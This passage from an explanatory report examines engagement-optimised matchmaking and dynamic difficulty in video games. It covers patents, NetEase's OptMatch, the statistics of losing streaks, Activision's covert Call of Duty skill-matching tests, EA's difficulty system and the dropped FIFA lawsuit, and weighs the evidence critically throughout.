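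Three of the researchers then agreed on labels for the sales methods in each document. They labelled 12 of the 13 "exploitation of player data", meaning the company uses what it knows about a player to set the terms or timing of an offer. Seven involved limited disclosure, where buyers don't learn something important about the product, and five manipulated prices. Activision's matchmaker received the first two labels. Another document describes mystery boxes whose odds depend on how much the player has already spent, and a third describes an item that shortens a wait by an amount the buyer may not learn until after using it.

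King and colleagues also read the terms of use of 12 companies and compared them with Australian consumer law. Nine companies ruled out refunds. The researchers concluded that some of the systems could be called unfair or exploitative, chiefly because the seller knows a great deal about the buyer, who knows little about the product and has little or no remedy under the terms.

The review is a weak guide to the industry as a whole. Nine of the 13 documents came from one mobile games company, Kabam. Five are identified by the numbers of published applications rather than granted patents, including Activision's, although the patent office had granted it by then. The researchers judged written designs without observing any players. In one place they went beyond the text, describing the junior player as matched "against" a superior one. They present the review as a selective overview of what such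 systems could do. They also warn that companies leave many inventions unpatented to avoid disclosing them, so a publisher may use a method that no patent search would find.

### Marvel Rivals and a paper on fair matches

Many players suspected Marvel Rivals, a free six-against-six shooter from NetEase, of using EOMM, although they had no patent to cite. They suspected it partly because NetEase staff had published a research paper on a matchmaking system called OptMatch. In August 2025 NetEase denied using EOMM and released a video explaining its matchmaking.

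Gong, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *OptMatch*, describe a system that tries to make team games close. It learns from past matches which characters tend to win together and which tend to beat which. It then predicts the score of a proposed match and rates the match as

1 − |score A − score B| / (score A + score B)

A predicted score of 100 to 90 gives a rating of about 0.95, and a score of 10 to 0 gives a rating of zero. For each group of waiting players, the system compares several line-ups and picks the one with the highest rating. In a live A/B test in NetEase's game Fever Basketball, the average gap between teams was 6.1 points under OptMatch and 10.1 under the existing matchmaker. The researchers didn't report any effect on retention.

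The OptMatch paper does give players some reason for suspicion. Gong and colleagues say the goal is player satisfaction and suggest a low risk of churn as one way to measure it. They assume that fair games are more satisfying and optimise for fairness instead, but note that a slight change to the network would let it predict each player's satisfaction directly. NetEase researchers later tested that kind of change in the EnMatch trial, where the engagement version of OptMatch produced more matches than the fair one. The trial is much better grounds for suspicion than the paper, because it shows that NetEase has tuned matchmaking for engagement on real players. But it took place in other games, so it doesn't show what Marvel Rivals does.

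### Why losing streaks prove little

A player who loses five games in a row may well feel that someone arranged it. To see how often this happens by chance, suppose that every game is an independent coin toss, and let q(n) be the probability of playing n games without ever losing five in a row. For the first such run to end at game n, the player must lose the last five games, win the one before them, and have had no such run earlier. That gives

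q(n) = q(n−1) − q(n−6) / 64

for n of 6 or more. The starting values are q(0) to q(4) = 1 and q(5) = 31/32. Working up to 50 games gives q(50) = 0.448, so **the chance of at least one run of five losses in 50 even games is about 55 percent**. Even a run of ten losses has a chance of about 2 percent. Among a million players with 50 games each, some 20,000 would have one, and they are the people most likely to post about it.

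Losing streaks aren't a reliable sign of EOMM. The version that Electronic Arts simulated gives extra wins to good players who have been losing, so it should shorten their losing streaks, while a system that had learned to exploit "rage retention" would lengthen them. Streaks can also grow without any tuning, because people get tired, play worse when they are annoyed, or keep queuing with a friend who is playing badly.

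A more careful player might count how often they win after two straight losses. If tuning raises that rate from 50 to 55 percent, the player would need about 780 games that follow two losses to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Only about a quarter of games follow two losses, so the player would need some 3,100 games in all, or more than 500 hours at ten minutes each.

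Players could pool their records, but averaging their individual win rates can mislead them. Suppose everyone plays three fair games, and we work out each person's win rate in games that follow a loss. The average of those rates is 58 percent, although half of all such games are wins, because a player with only one such game counts as much as a player with two. This bias makes a fair matchmaker look as if it favoured players who had just lost, though the effect shrinks as records get longer.

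Even if players count correctly, an ordinary skill-based matchmaker can produce the pattern they would look for. In an Elo system with a step size of 20, a player who loses two even games drops 20 points and then meets slightly weaker opponents. If the old rating was right, the player now has a 53 percent chance of winning the next game. After five losses, the chance is 57 percent.

### Records and tests that would settle it

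To settle the Marvel Rivals dispute, an auditor would need the matchmaker's logs. For every match, these should include who was waiting, each player's rating, the line-ups the software considered, and its prediction for each line-up. The auditor could then compare players with the same rating who were waiting at the same time. If those on losing streaks consistently got better odds of winning, the matchmaker would be using recent results in some way. It could still be using them to estimate short-term skill, so the auditor would also need to know what the software maximises.

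NetEase could also hide recent wins and losses from the matchmaker for a random half of players, apart from their effect on the ordinary rating. If the predicted odds after a losing streak were the same in both halves, the matchmaker would not be reacting to streaks.

Activision's method is easier to test from outside, because the system chooses the map and the other players before the match starts. Volunteers could set up similar accounts and randomly choose which ones buy a certain rifle. If half of all games normally take place on maps that suit the rifle, and buyers get such maps 60 percent of the time, about 400 games in each group would usually reveal the difference. But a negative result would apply only to that item and those weeks, and publishers don't always announce when they change a matchmaker. The Call of Duty team keeps the dates of its matchmaking tests secret because, it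 says, knowing them might affect players' feedback and the data.

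## Call of Duty's hidden tests of skill matching

Activision ran one of these tests in early 2024 without telling players. For about a month, half of the people playing Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III in North America got matches with a wider range of skill than usual, while the other half kept the ordinary matchmaker. Activision published the results later that year in a white paper, *Matchmaking Series: The Role of Skill in Matchmaking*. The paper is the company's account of its own product, and nobody outside the company has checked the data.

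### What happened when matching got looser

The matchmaker builds a lobby, the group of players who will share a match, by adding one party at a time. A party is a group of friends who queue together, or one person queuing alone. The matchmaker limits how far a party's average skill can be from the lobby's average, and how wide the skill gap can be between the lobby's best and worst players. Both limits relax the longer people wait. For the test, Activision loosened these limits but didn't remove them.

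Small differences in skill can decide a match. Activision gives the example of 12 exactly average players in two teams of six. If one of the 12 were instead better than 80 percent of all players, that player's team would win more than 70 percent of the time.

After a month, Activision divided the players with looser matching into ten equal groups by skill and compared each group with the corresponding tenth of the players on the ordinary matchmaker. The table gives the main results.

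| Measure | Less skilled players | Most skilled tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Returning within 14 days | Down in all nine lower tenths | Up |
| Quitting during a match | Up across 80 percent of all players | Down |
| Blowouts | Up | Up |
| Kills per minute | Down for the weakest 20 to 30 percent, no significant change for the next 60 percent | Up |

A blowout here is a Team Deathmatch game won by more than 30 points. In this mode, the side with more kills wins.

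Some press reports got the figure for quitting wrong. McEvoy wrote in *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* that the quit rate "rose by 80%". Activision claims that quitting rose across 80 percent of players, which shows how widespread the increase was but not how large. If players had been leaving 10 percent of their matches, an 80 percent rise would take that to 18 percent, whereas Activision's claim could be true if eight of the ten groups had gone from 10 to 10.5 percent.

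McEvoy's headline contains a subtler error, which PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players* shares. Both say that over 90 percent of players played less, but Activision measured the return rates of whole groups, not changes in individuals. It found that 90 percent of players belonged to groups that came back less often. If a group's return rate falls from 80 to 79 percent, only about one player in 100 has behaved differently.

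Activision concedes that the effect on returning players "may appear small" but argues that it would compound. If 1 percent fewer players came back each fortnight, for example, the game would have 23 percent fewer players after a year than it otherwise would. That assumes the effect stays constant, which a one-month test can't establish. The people who most dislike uneven matches might leave first, and then the losses would slow. Activision expects the opposite. It argues that when the weakest players leave, those just above them become the weakest, start losing heavily and leave in turn, until only experts remain.

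Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel*, a summary written for players, cites older Call of Duty games as evidence of this spiral, since most of their remaining players are highly skilled. But it also says those games have similar matchmaking systems. If so, skill-based matching didn't prevent the spiral there, and the weaker players may simply have moved on to newer games.

The test also had a technical weakness. Friends can play together even if the company has put them in different halves of the experiment, so some players assigned to the ordinary matchmaker will have ended up in the looser matches. This kind of mixing usually makes a difference look smaller than it is, so it doesn't undermine the main finding that looser matching drove away some players in every group except the best.

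### One player's easy win

A matchmaker can only shift wins and high scoreboard finishes from one player to another. Activision compared two Call of Duty games, one with little skill matching and one with tighter matching. Players from the weakest tenth finished in the bottom half of a Team Deathmatch close to 90 percent of the time in the first game and about 75 percent of the time in the second. The games surely differed in other ways, so matching may not explain the whole gap. Either way, better players must have taken the low finishes that the weakest players avoided.

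The same arithmetic applies to Activision's claim that 80 to 90 percent of players finish higher when the matchmaker considers skill. The average finishing position in a match is fixed. If everyone plays equally often and nine tenths of players each move up by one percentile, the remaining tenth must drop by an average of nine. These players had an obvious reason to complain, but the company could learn little from their complaints about how everyone else fared.

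An average over all players can therefore hide which players a change harms. Suppose looser matching made each of the nine lower tenths of players by skill 1 percentage point more likely to quit a match, and the top tenth 10 points less likely. Average quitting would fall by 0.1 points, and a studio that looked only at the average would count the change as a small success, although it had made things worse for nine players in ten. This is why the breakdown by skill is the most useful feature of Activision's white paper.

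The same conflict appears in games other than shooters. *Match experiences affect interest* analysed about six million matches by more than 262,000 players of the online game Everybody's Marble. Churn rose when players met much stronger opponents, and weaker opponents reduced churn more than equal ones did. But only one side of a match can have the weaker opponent. The Electronic Arts design would give that advantage to good players on losing streaks, while loosening the limits in Call of Duty gave it mostly to players who were already winning.

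### The tighter test that Activision rejected

Activision ran the opposite experiment in the same game, tightening skill matching. Quitting fell for 90 percent of players, and weaker players got more kills and higher scores per minute, but the most skilled players did worse. Activision didn't adopt the change, explaining that it continues "to strive for a balance".

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the white paper, where Activision defends skill matching mainly because it benefits most players. One possible explanation is that Activision thinks it would be unfair to make the best players' matches any harder. Another is that the best players contribute more to the company's totals. Suppose the top tenth of players account for 30 percent of all hours played. If tighter matching cut their playing time by 5 percent and raised everyone else's by 1 percent, total playing time would fall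 by 0.8 percent. A company that maximised hours would reject the change, even though it benefited 90 percent of players. Activision doesn't report how the tighter test affected total hours, so we can't tell whether anything like this happened.

Tighter matching also leaves fewer acceptable opponents for each player, so all players may wait longer or get a slower connection. Activision ranks both connection and waiting time above skill.

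After a similar loosening test in Modern Warfare (2019), Activision tried a compromise that protected the weakest 25 percent of players and loosened matching for the other 75 percent. Within two weeks there were fewer players, more quitting and fewer total hours played. A likely reason is that protecting one group exposes the next. Someone who is better than 30 percent of all players is better than only about 7 percent of those in the looser pool, and so becomes one of its weakest players.

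### What players asked for

Critics of strict skill-based matchmaking (SBMM) have a reasonable case. PC Gamer describes players who don't want to "sweat" in every match of a game that most people play casually, and would rather have a mix of matches they dominate and matches in which they get crushed. According to the Dexerto article *Black Ops 7 devs reveal players are actually choosing SBMM playlist more* (Mackay, 2025), skilled players felt punished for playing well, because a strong performance led to tougher opponents. The better a matchmaker works, the less players' results reflect their improvement, since it finds them tougher opponents as they improve.

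Activision gave in to pressure over skill matching in October 2025. PC Gamer's *Call of Duty may have finally blinked on SBMM* reported that the public trial, or beta, of Black Ops 7, the next game in the series, offered two playlists with the same maps and modes, one with "drastically reduced" skill matching. GamesRadar+'s *Activision finally gives in and confirms Call of Duty Black Ops 7* said that players who commented loved the reduced matching, and also credited pressure from a rival shooter, Battlefield 6. Within a week Treyarch, the studio behind the game, announced that "minimal skill consideration" would be the default, which PC Gamer's *After warring with fans for years, Black Ops 7 will finally ditch* called a reversal of the series' direction. The game came out in November with what Treyarch called open matchmaking. Treyarch kept one playlist with strict matching and let lobbies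 stay together between matches, as Destructoid reported.

By early December, Treyarch was reporting that more and more players were choosing the strict playlist, according to Mackay. Players had asked for open matching, so their stated preferences seemed to conflict with what economists call their revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices.

But the players who asked for open matching may not have been the ones who switched to the strict playlist. A skilled player who campaigns online for open matching is acting consistently, and so is a weaker player who chooses strict matching. Preferences also depend on who else is playing. Open matching is most fun for strong players while weaker opponents are around, and each weaker player who leaves makes it less fun for the rest. Activision had predicted in its 2024 summary that low- and mid-skill players would be unlikely to use a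 playlist that ignored skill.

A player's choice between labelled playlists is better evidence of what they want than their return rate, because they know what they are choosing. It is still imperfect evidence, since a growing number of players can be a small share of the total, and some may have picked the strict playlist for its mix of modes.

The next change, in July 2026, is harder to classify as looser or tighter matching. Activision gave several Black Ops 7 playlists, including the main Quick Play option, a new system "inspired by" the first two Black Ops games, and kept some open playlists alongside it, according to GamesRadar+'s *Activision admits Call of Duty matchmaking used to be better*. Mahmoud's *Call of Duty is further reducing skill-based matchmaking* took this as another loosening. Activision's explanation a few days later, as quoted in Mahmoud's *Call of Duty offers 'clarity'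 on new matchmaking system*, promised better-balanced teams, a "wide match variety", fuller matches and a better experience for friends of different skill levels, but didn't quite say that matching would be looser. Most playlists had been open since launch, so the new system may well have been tighter than what it replaced. Activision later said only that it was not a return to the tighter matching of recent games, so it probably lies somewhere between that and open matching.

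Modern Warfare 4 came out on 23 October 2026. According to Insider Gaming, its developer, Infinity Ward, had said it would "not revert directly back" to the older approach and would be transparent about the system before launch. Activision's notes on the August beta (*Call of Duty*, 2026) list an open playlist next to Quick Play. Highton (2026) reported in *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Doesn't Have Open Matchmaking Playlist* that players found no playlist with that label when multiplayer went live.

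A day later, Highton (2026) corrected that report in *Does Modern Warfare 4 Have SBMM or Open Matchmaking?* The YouTuber TheXclusiveAce had found that a group of playlists called Popular Modes kept lobbies together and seemed to mix skill levels much more than the others. Highton's own matches there also had persistent lobbies. So the game seems to have launched with open matching, but players weren't told where to find it. The evidence comes from a few hours of play, and a persistent lobby doesn't prove that players were matched without regard to skill. If the finding is right, players lost the informed choice between the two systems that they had in Black Ops 7.

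Kotzer (2026) reports in *Modern Warfare Director Says 'Perfect' Matchmaking A Pipe Dream* that multiplayer director Joe Cecot doubts any matchmaking system could satisfy everyone. Cecot is almost certainly right, because every match has a losing side.

### What the figures after each change can tell us

In August 2026, Activision released its most detailed comparison of open and standard matching, in posts quoted by Insider Gaming's *Modern Warfare 4 Beta Matchmaking Will Use 'New System'*. The figures cover Black Ops 7 from launch until the July change. For 80 percent of players, open matching had 32.7 percent higher quit rates than standard matching, 14.4 percent fewer kills per minute, 5.3 percent lower win rates and 59.2 percent more ratings of "Not Fun".

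Activision didn't give figures for the other 20 percent, who are presumably the most skilled and who did well under open matching, but we can estimate their win rate. If everyone won half of their standard matches, a win rate 5.3 percent lower would be about 47.4 percent. Since half of all results must be wins, the remaining fifth would have to win about 61 percent of their open matches, assuming everyone plays equally often and there are no draws.

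Unlike the 2024 test, this comparison wasn't randomised. Open matching was the default, and people had to seek out the strict playlist. Those who did probably already liked strict matching, which alone could explain its fewer "Not Fun" ratings. The playlists may also have differed in maps and modes. On a playlist that repeats one small map, Nuketown, Activision says quitting was 141 percent higher under open matching and the "most competitive players" left one match in three. But in the 2024 test, the top tenth quit less when matching was looser. Either something about the Nuketown playlist encouraged people to leave, or "most competitive" doesn't mean most skilled.

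Activision also said that quitting had fallen in every skill group since the July change, by 41 percent for more than half of players, and that people were "sticking around longer", according to GamesRadar+'s *Modern Warfare 4 beta hasn't even started yet*. It said search times had fallen too, but players disputed this, citing tests by TheXclusiveAce that suggested searches took longer.

A fall in quitting after an update doesn't show that new matchmaking caused it. The July update also started a new season of content. The new system was also meant to keep matches full, which could reduce quitting by itself, since people often leave when their team is short of players. The average quit rate can also fall because the mix of players changes. Suppose half of a game's players quit 20 percent of their matches and the other half quit 5 percent, for an average of 12.5 percent. If half of the first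 group stop playing the game, the average drops by a fifth, to 10 percent, although nobody is happier with their matches.

Launches are even worse as experiments, because almost everything changes at once. Activision's *Call of Duty* (2026) launch notes for Modern Warfare 4 list 20 multiplayer maps, 33 weapons, a new progression system, and changes to movement and to where players reappear after dying. The story campaign opened first, and other parts followed over several days. Barker (2026), in *Call of Duty*, describes brutal early feedback, including the verdict "Worst Call of Duty ever". If many players leave by Christmas, the weapons or the maps could be the cause just as easily as the missing open playlist, which critics of skill matching will blame.

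Public evidence on retention is therefore very uneven. A large A/B test of the 2024 loosening found lower return rates in nine of ten skill groups. The figures for the November 2025 switch to open matching cover quitting and fun but not return rates. For July 2026, there is the company's remark about people staying longer. There don't seem to be any figures yet for Modern Warfare 4. Activision could get good ones by giving a random half of the new game's players the older matchmaker, and given its history of undisclosed tests, it may already be doing so.

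### Protecting weaker players, or keeping them

One reading is that Activision protected its weaker players from a vocal minority. The 2024 results fit this well, since looser matching helped the best tenth of players, while everyone else came back less often and the weakest got fewer kills. People who are losing badly tend to leave rather than campaign for better matches, so without such tests a studio would hear mainly from the winners. Activision also kept most of its skill matching through years of complaints.

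Activision's later decisions fit less well with the idea that it was protecting weaker players. It had already rejected tighter matching, even though tighter matching reduced quitting for 90 percent of players, and in 2025 it made open matching the default despite evidence that this would hurt most of them. It made that change when a competitor threatened to attract stronger players.

The other reading is that Activision took continued play as proof of enjoyment. Activision admits that "there is no direct measure" of fun and says it relies on how long people keep playing, how often they quit, match results and surveys. The white paper mentions self-reported fun several times, but only to say that blowouts and quitting go with lower ratings, and that shorter playing time is also a bad sign. It doesn't report whether players with looser matching rated the game as less fun than those with the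 ordinary matchmaker, though the A/B test could have shown this directly. According to Highton, Treyarch later gave "Increased Engagement" as its reason for moving back towards skill matching in Black Ops 7.

Quitting correlates with low fun ratings, but a change can reduce quitting without making the game more fun. If Activision suspended everyone who left a match early, for example, quitting would fall and nobody would enjoy the game more. A higher return rate doesn't necessarily mean more fun either, since people come back for many reasons besides enjoyment.

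Even so, the second reading is weaker here than it might be elsewhere. Leaving a match halfway through is a fairly direct sign that someone isn't enjoying it, much more so than a low total of hours, and looser matching made most players leave more often. The "Not Fun" ratings from 2026 also weaken that reading, despite the selection problem. And the publisher's interest in keeping weaker players overlaps with those players' interest in not being badly beaten. Both readings could be true. Activision may have used retention as a proxy for enjoyment and, for weaker players, been mostly right.

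By contrast, the best tenth of players came back more often with looser matching, consistent with the preference many of them had stated. Activision's argument that looser matching would hurt them in the long run, once their weaker opponents had left, is a prediction rather than a test result. The company was asking them to accept harder matches for everyone else's sake, and until 2024 it had published no evidence that would let them judge whether this was fair.

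The 2024 test was covert, and for a month it gave worse matches to most players in the half with looser skill matching. It wasn't designed to keep them playing and had the opposite effect, so it is better described as an experiment without consent than as manipulation. An unlabelled open playlist in Modern Warfare 4 would be closer to manipulation, since it would steer people into a kind of match that they might have avoided if they had known.

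Activision could settle much of the argument with data it probably has. It surveys players about fun and randomly assigns them to matchmakers, so it could publish the fun ratings for both groups in a test, broken down by skill. If players in the lower tenths of skill enjoyed looser matching less, the company's case would be strong. If they enjoyed it just as much but played less, Activision's tighter matching would have protected its player numbers more than players' enjoyment.

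## Electronic Arts' difficulty system and the FIFA lawsuit

Every win in a matched game requires someone else to lose, but a single-player puzzle game can give one person an easier board without giving anyone else a harder one. Electronic Arts built a system that chose how hard each round would be and used it in several of its mobile games. Xue, Wu and colleagues described the system in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), presented at the same conference as Chen and colleagues' paper on engagement-optimised matchmaking. The two papers share four authors.

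Xue and colleagues' system sets the difficulty of each round to maximise the number of rounds a person plays over the whole game. Most earlier systems adjusted the difficulty only after a player seemed bored or frustrated. Xue and colleagues object that this gives no way to work out how much easier the game should become, and that an immediate adjustment may not be best in the long run.

### A game as a map of attempts

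The method describes a player's state with two numbers, the level and the attempt, so a third try at level 12 is a different state from a fourth. After each round, the player wins and moves to the first attempt at the next level, loses and tries again, or quits for good, which in practice means not playing for seven days.

Let w be the chance of winning the round, c_W the chance of quitting after a win, and c_L the chance of quitting after a loss. Then the chance of moving up is w(1 − c_W), the chance of retrying is (1 − w)(1 − c_L), and the chance of quitting is the remainder. The software controls only w, by making the round easier or harder.

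Now let R(k, t) be the number of rounds a player can expect to play from attempt t at level k onwards, including the current one. It equals one round plus the expected rounds that follow a win or a loss:

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − c_W) × R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − c_L) × R(k, t+1)

(The paper prints R(k+1, t) for the state after a win, apparently by mistake, since its text sends every winner to a first attempt.)

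The right-hand side is linear in w, so the best value of w is always at one end of the permitted range. If (1 − c_W) × R(k+1, 1) is larger than (1 − c_L) × R(k, t+1), a win leads to more future play than a loss and the system should pick the easiest round available; if it is smaller, the system should pick the hardest. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the game, where no rounds remain. Xue and colleagues cap attempts at 30 per level and count one round for anyone who reaches the cap.

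The quitting rates come from earlier players' records and depend only on the level and the number of the attempt. Two people on their fifth try at level 40 therefore get the same treatment, however differently they play. In the model, a loss on a nearly impossible board is also no more likely to make someone quit than a loss on an easy one. Chen and colleagues simplified in a similar way by assuming that only the result of a match matters, not the opponent.

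### Three levels by hand

Suppose a game has three levels, and the software can give the player either a 75 percent or a 15 percent chance of winning each round. Two percent of players quit after a win, 10 percent after a first loss on a level, and 40 percent after a second loss on it. Anyone who reaches a third attempt counts as playing one more round.

The calculation starts with the second attempt at level 3. A win ends the game, but after a loss 60 percent of players come back for one more round, so a loss adds 0.6 rounds on average. The hard board therefore gives more expected rounds, with a total of 1 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 1.51. The same method gives the values for the other states.

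| Level | Attempt | Future rounds after a win | Future rounds after a loss | Best board | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | Hard | 1.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.36 | Hard | 2.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.11 | 0.60 | Easy | 2.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.11 | 2.46 | Hard | 3.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.34 | 0.60 | Easy | 3.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.34 | 3.29 | Easy | 4.33 |

On level 2, the best policy is to make the player likely to lose the first attempt and win the second. Most people come back after one loss, so it adds a round with little risk that they quit, but a second loss would drive too many away.

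If every board were easy, the average player would play 3.41 rounds, and 74 percent would finish the game without a third attempt at any level. Under the optimal policy, the average rises to 4.33 rounds, but only 17 percent finish without a third attempt. The 27 percent increase in engagement comes mostly from preventing players from finishing the game.

This small example exaggerates the problem. A loss doesn't use up a level, which matters a great deal when there are only three. In a game with hundreds of levels, most of which a typical player never sees, it makes almost no difference early on. There the calculation favours easy boards wherever losing makes people more likely to quit. It would still favour hard boards near the end of the game, or on any level where people tend to stop after winning. Xue and colleagues chose to count rounds partly because they didn't want a system that rushed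 players to the finish by making everything easy.

### Six months in a puzzle game

Their abstract mentions use in multiple Electronic Arts games, but they give results for only one, an unnamed mobile match-three puzzle game with more than 200 levels. Players swap neighbouring pieces to line up three of the same colour.

The game generates each starting board from a "seed", a number between 0 and 99. Some seeds put many pieces of one colour close together. On one level, players won 75 percent of rounds with the easiest seed and 15 percent with the hardest, so they needed an average of 1.3 attempts with the easiest and 6.7 with the hardest. Changing a level's goal would also have altered the difficulty, but players would have noticed on their next try and felt less proud of winning. Players don't notice a change of seed because they expect a different board each time.

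Xue and colleagues first checked whether difficulty was related to quitting. Between levels 21 and 80, player numbers fell steeply at the hardest levels. But people also left during the first 20 levels, which were easy, and few left above level 80, where the levels were very hard. These are only correlations, so the team ran an A/B test, starting two weeks after the game's worldwide release. The control group got random seeds, as before, and the other group got seeds that the system chose. The table shows how much more the second group played.

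| Phase | Share of players with the system | More rounds (Apple / Android) | More playing time (Apple / Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, about a month | 10% | 4.4% / 4.5% | 4.4% / 4.8% |
| 2, about a month | 40% | 7.0% / 7.9% | 7.9% / 9.0% |
| 3, about four months and continuing | 70% | 7.2% / 6.3% | 8.0% / 7.3% |

The abstract's "up to 9%" is the largest of these figures. The gains in the first phase were probably smaller because the system was relying on data from a trial release with somewhat different levels. Rounds averaged about three and a half minutes in both groups, so people with the system spent more time playing and weren't just getting through rounds faster.

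The paper gives each group's share of players but not the number of people in it. It also reports only total play, so the gain could come from many people playing slightly more or from a few staying for months instead of quitting.

The effect on spending is even less certain. Xue and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in purchase revenue and call the effect neutral, but they publish no amounts or margins of error. When a small minority of players do most of the spending, revenue varies a lot by chance, and a test can easily miss a change of a few percent. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mainly retained players who were close to quitting and unlikely to spend anyway. In a later trial described by Columbia Business School, easier rounds reduced purchases within the round but increased revenue overall.

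Nobody appears to have asked the players whether they enjoyed the game more. Xue and colleagues also don't report how often the system picked hard boards, the figure that would best show whether it was helping players past levels where they were stuck or holding them back. Their remarks suggest it was helping. They say the system "saves" players at high risk of leaving, and that when it kept recommending easier boards for a level, designers knew to make that level easier for everyone.

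Better-matched difficulty doesn't necessarily make a game more enjoyable, either. In *Evaluating the impact of MDP-based level assembly on player experience*, Biemer and Cooper tested adaptive levels in two games with 160 people each. A fixed sequence of levels was too easy in one game and too hard in the other, and the adaptive versions produced a better balance of wins and losses. Yet players' questionnaire answers about their experience hardly differed between versions. Each version had only 40 players, who each played for about ten minutes, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and it didn't measure effects over months.

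Even with these gaps, this evidence is much stronger than the matchmaking paper's, which only simulated players' decisions to quit. The puzzle game test ran for about six months with real people deciding whether to keep playing, which puts it on the fourth rung of the ladder of evidence, close to the fifth. The difficulty system was also easier to test than a matchmaker, because the two groups couldn't affect each other's games.

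The system was designed to be covert and served the company, so it meets the working definition of manipulation. Like the father who secretly lets his daughter win at draughts, it may still have been good for most players. The main reason to doubt this is that the software measured what players wanted only by how long they played.

### The patents

Electronic Arts had applied for a patent on this kind of system in March 2016, and received it two years later. Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues (2018) open *Dynamic difficulty adjustment* by stating that developers typically want their software "to engage users for as long as possible". They then argue that the longer someone plays a game, the more likely they are to enjoy it. This treats playing time as a proxy for enjoyment without considering when longer play might not mean more enjoyment.

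Claim 1 covers a system that collects data on a player, predicts how likely the player is to quit, and uses the prediction to set a "knob", meaning any variable that changes the state of the game. In one example, the software sets the game to "easy" when the risk of quitting is "high". A narrower claim requires that the player be unable to see the change. The inventors criticise racing games that speed up a driver who has fallen behind, because players notice and may stop playing.

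The patent describes much more than the puzzle system. Its predictions can draw on a player's win rate, spending and age, and even on freezing weather where the player lives. The adjustments can change a character's speed, throwing accuracy or response to the controls. A model could also predict how much a player will spend on in-game items. The claims, however, concern quitting and difficulty, and none covers using difficulty to sell something, whereas Activision's matchmaking patent is explicitly about purchases. The inventors also mention that a game might switch the adjustments off during a tournament.

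Electronic Arts has since extended the patent several times. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* summarises a follow-up from May 2019, and TweakTown's *EA could use AI to automatically scale a game's difficulty* describes a later application as a direct continuation of the earlier ones. A continuation reuses the original description with new claims, so it is weak evidence of new plans. When *EA patents Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment system in games* (Tyson, 2021) reported that Electronic Arts was considering such a system, the company replied that the uses in the patent were only examples and did not indicate its intentions.

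Electronic Arts has described the technology's purpose differently to players. In a forum post quoted in GamesRadar's *EA releases statement refuting claims of dynamic difficulty in FIFA 19*, community manager Andrew Mears wrote that the company designed it to explore how to help people who were stuck in part of a game. That is compatible with the patent, since helping people who are stuck is one way to keep them playing, but Mears's description omits that the software was built to maximise engagement.

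### A lawsuit over card packs

Mears was responding to a suspicion that had spread among players of FIFA, the football series now called EA Sports FC. In its Ultimate Team mode, players can buy packs of random cards, each representing a footballer with a rating of up to 99. Many fans believed the game secretly made good teams play badly. In November 2020, three customers sued Electronic Arts over this alleged practice in a federal court in California, in *Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2020). The suit was on behalf of everyone in the United States who had bought the 2017 to 2021 editions of FIFA, the American football series Madden NFL or the ice hockey series NHL.

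Jason Zajonc and the other plaintiffs alleged that hidden adjustments could make a footballer rated 90 run more slowly or miss passes, as if he had a lower rating. They described a "self-perpetuating cycle" in which the person using the card would conclude that their team was too weak and buy more packs in the hope of better cards. They also claimed that people who never bought a pack had paid too much for the game, because Electronic Arts had advertised an authentic simulation in which skill and team strength decided matches. They asked for refunds, a corrective advertising campaign and a ban on the alleged misrepresentations.

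The plaintiffs relied mainly on the patent as evidence of the technology. The complaint contains no code, internal documents or measurements from matches. Measurement might have been possible, because the alleged effects included running speed. Someone could have filmed the same footballer sprinting the same distance in many matches and checked whether he was slower when his team was ahead, after allowing for tiredness.

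The patent also fits the plaintiffs' theory poorly. It describes making a game easier for people who are likely to quit, whereas the theory requires a system that makes teams seem weak so that their owners will spend. To connect the two, the plaintiffs alleged that higher engagement leads directly to more spending. But in the puzzle game, the only public live test of the company's technology, people played more and the researchers detected no change in revenue.

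The theory has another problem in matches between two people. Slowing one player's footballers helps the opponent, who may then feel less need for new cards. Hidden adjustments could still raise total sales if defeats prompted more purchases than victories discouraged, but the plaintiffs didn't have the data to show this.

### Why the plaintiffs withdrew, and what remains open

The plaintiffs dropped the case on 11 February 2021, about three months after filing it (PocketGamer.biz, *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*). In *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, Electronic Arts says it gave them detailed technical information and let them speak to its engineers, and that this confirmed there was no difficulty adjustment or "scripting" (the players' word for software that steers a match towards a chosen result) in Ultimate Team. The company adds that the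 patented technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be".

This is reasonably good evidence that Ultimate Team did not have such a system. Lawyers in consumer class actions are usually paid only if they win or settle, so they would have had little reason to drop a claim against a rich company if they had found support for it. EA's denial is also unusually broad and specific. If it were false and the truth came out, the company would face a much stronger lawsuit than the first.

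But only Electronic Arts has given an account of what happened. The company didn't publish the technical information, so outsiders can't check which editions it covered or whether the plaintiffs' lawyers saw running code or only descriptions. The lawyers may also have decided that the case would cost too much to prove. No court ruled on the facts. According to *Voluntary Dismissal* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California's guide to the standard form, plaintiffs who drop a case this way can generally sue again if the time limit hasn't passed. It isn't clear whether these plaintiffs kept that right.

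Electronic Arts' denial of "anything similar" to difficulty adjustment covers only Ultimate Team matches. For the rest of FIFA, Madden and NHL, the company rules out only the patented technology, which doesn't exclude other kinds of adaptive difficulty in matches against the computer. One of the three plaintiffs, Danyael Williams, had bought Madden for a son who played single-player modes, so the statement about Ultimate Team doesn't address her complaint.

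Electronic Arts promises not to use the technology to give anyone an advantage or disadvantage in the online multiplayer modes of its other games. That promise does not cover a single-player puzzle game, so the denial is consistent with what Xue and colleagues reported.

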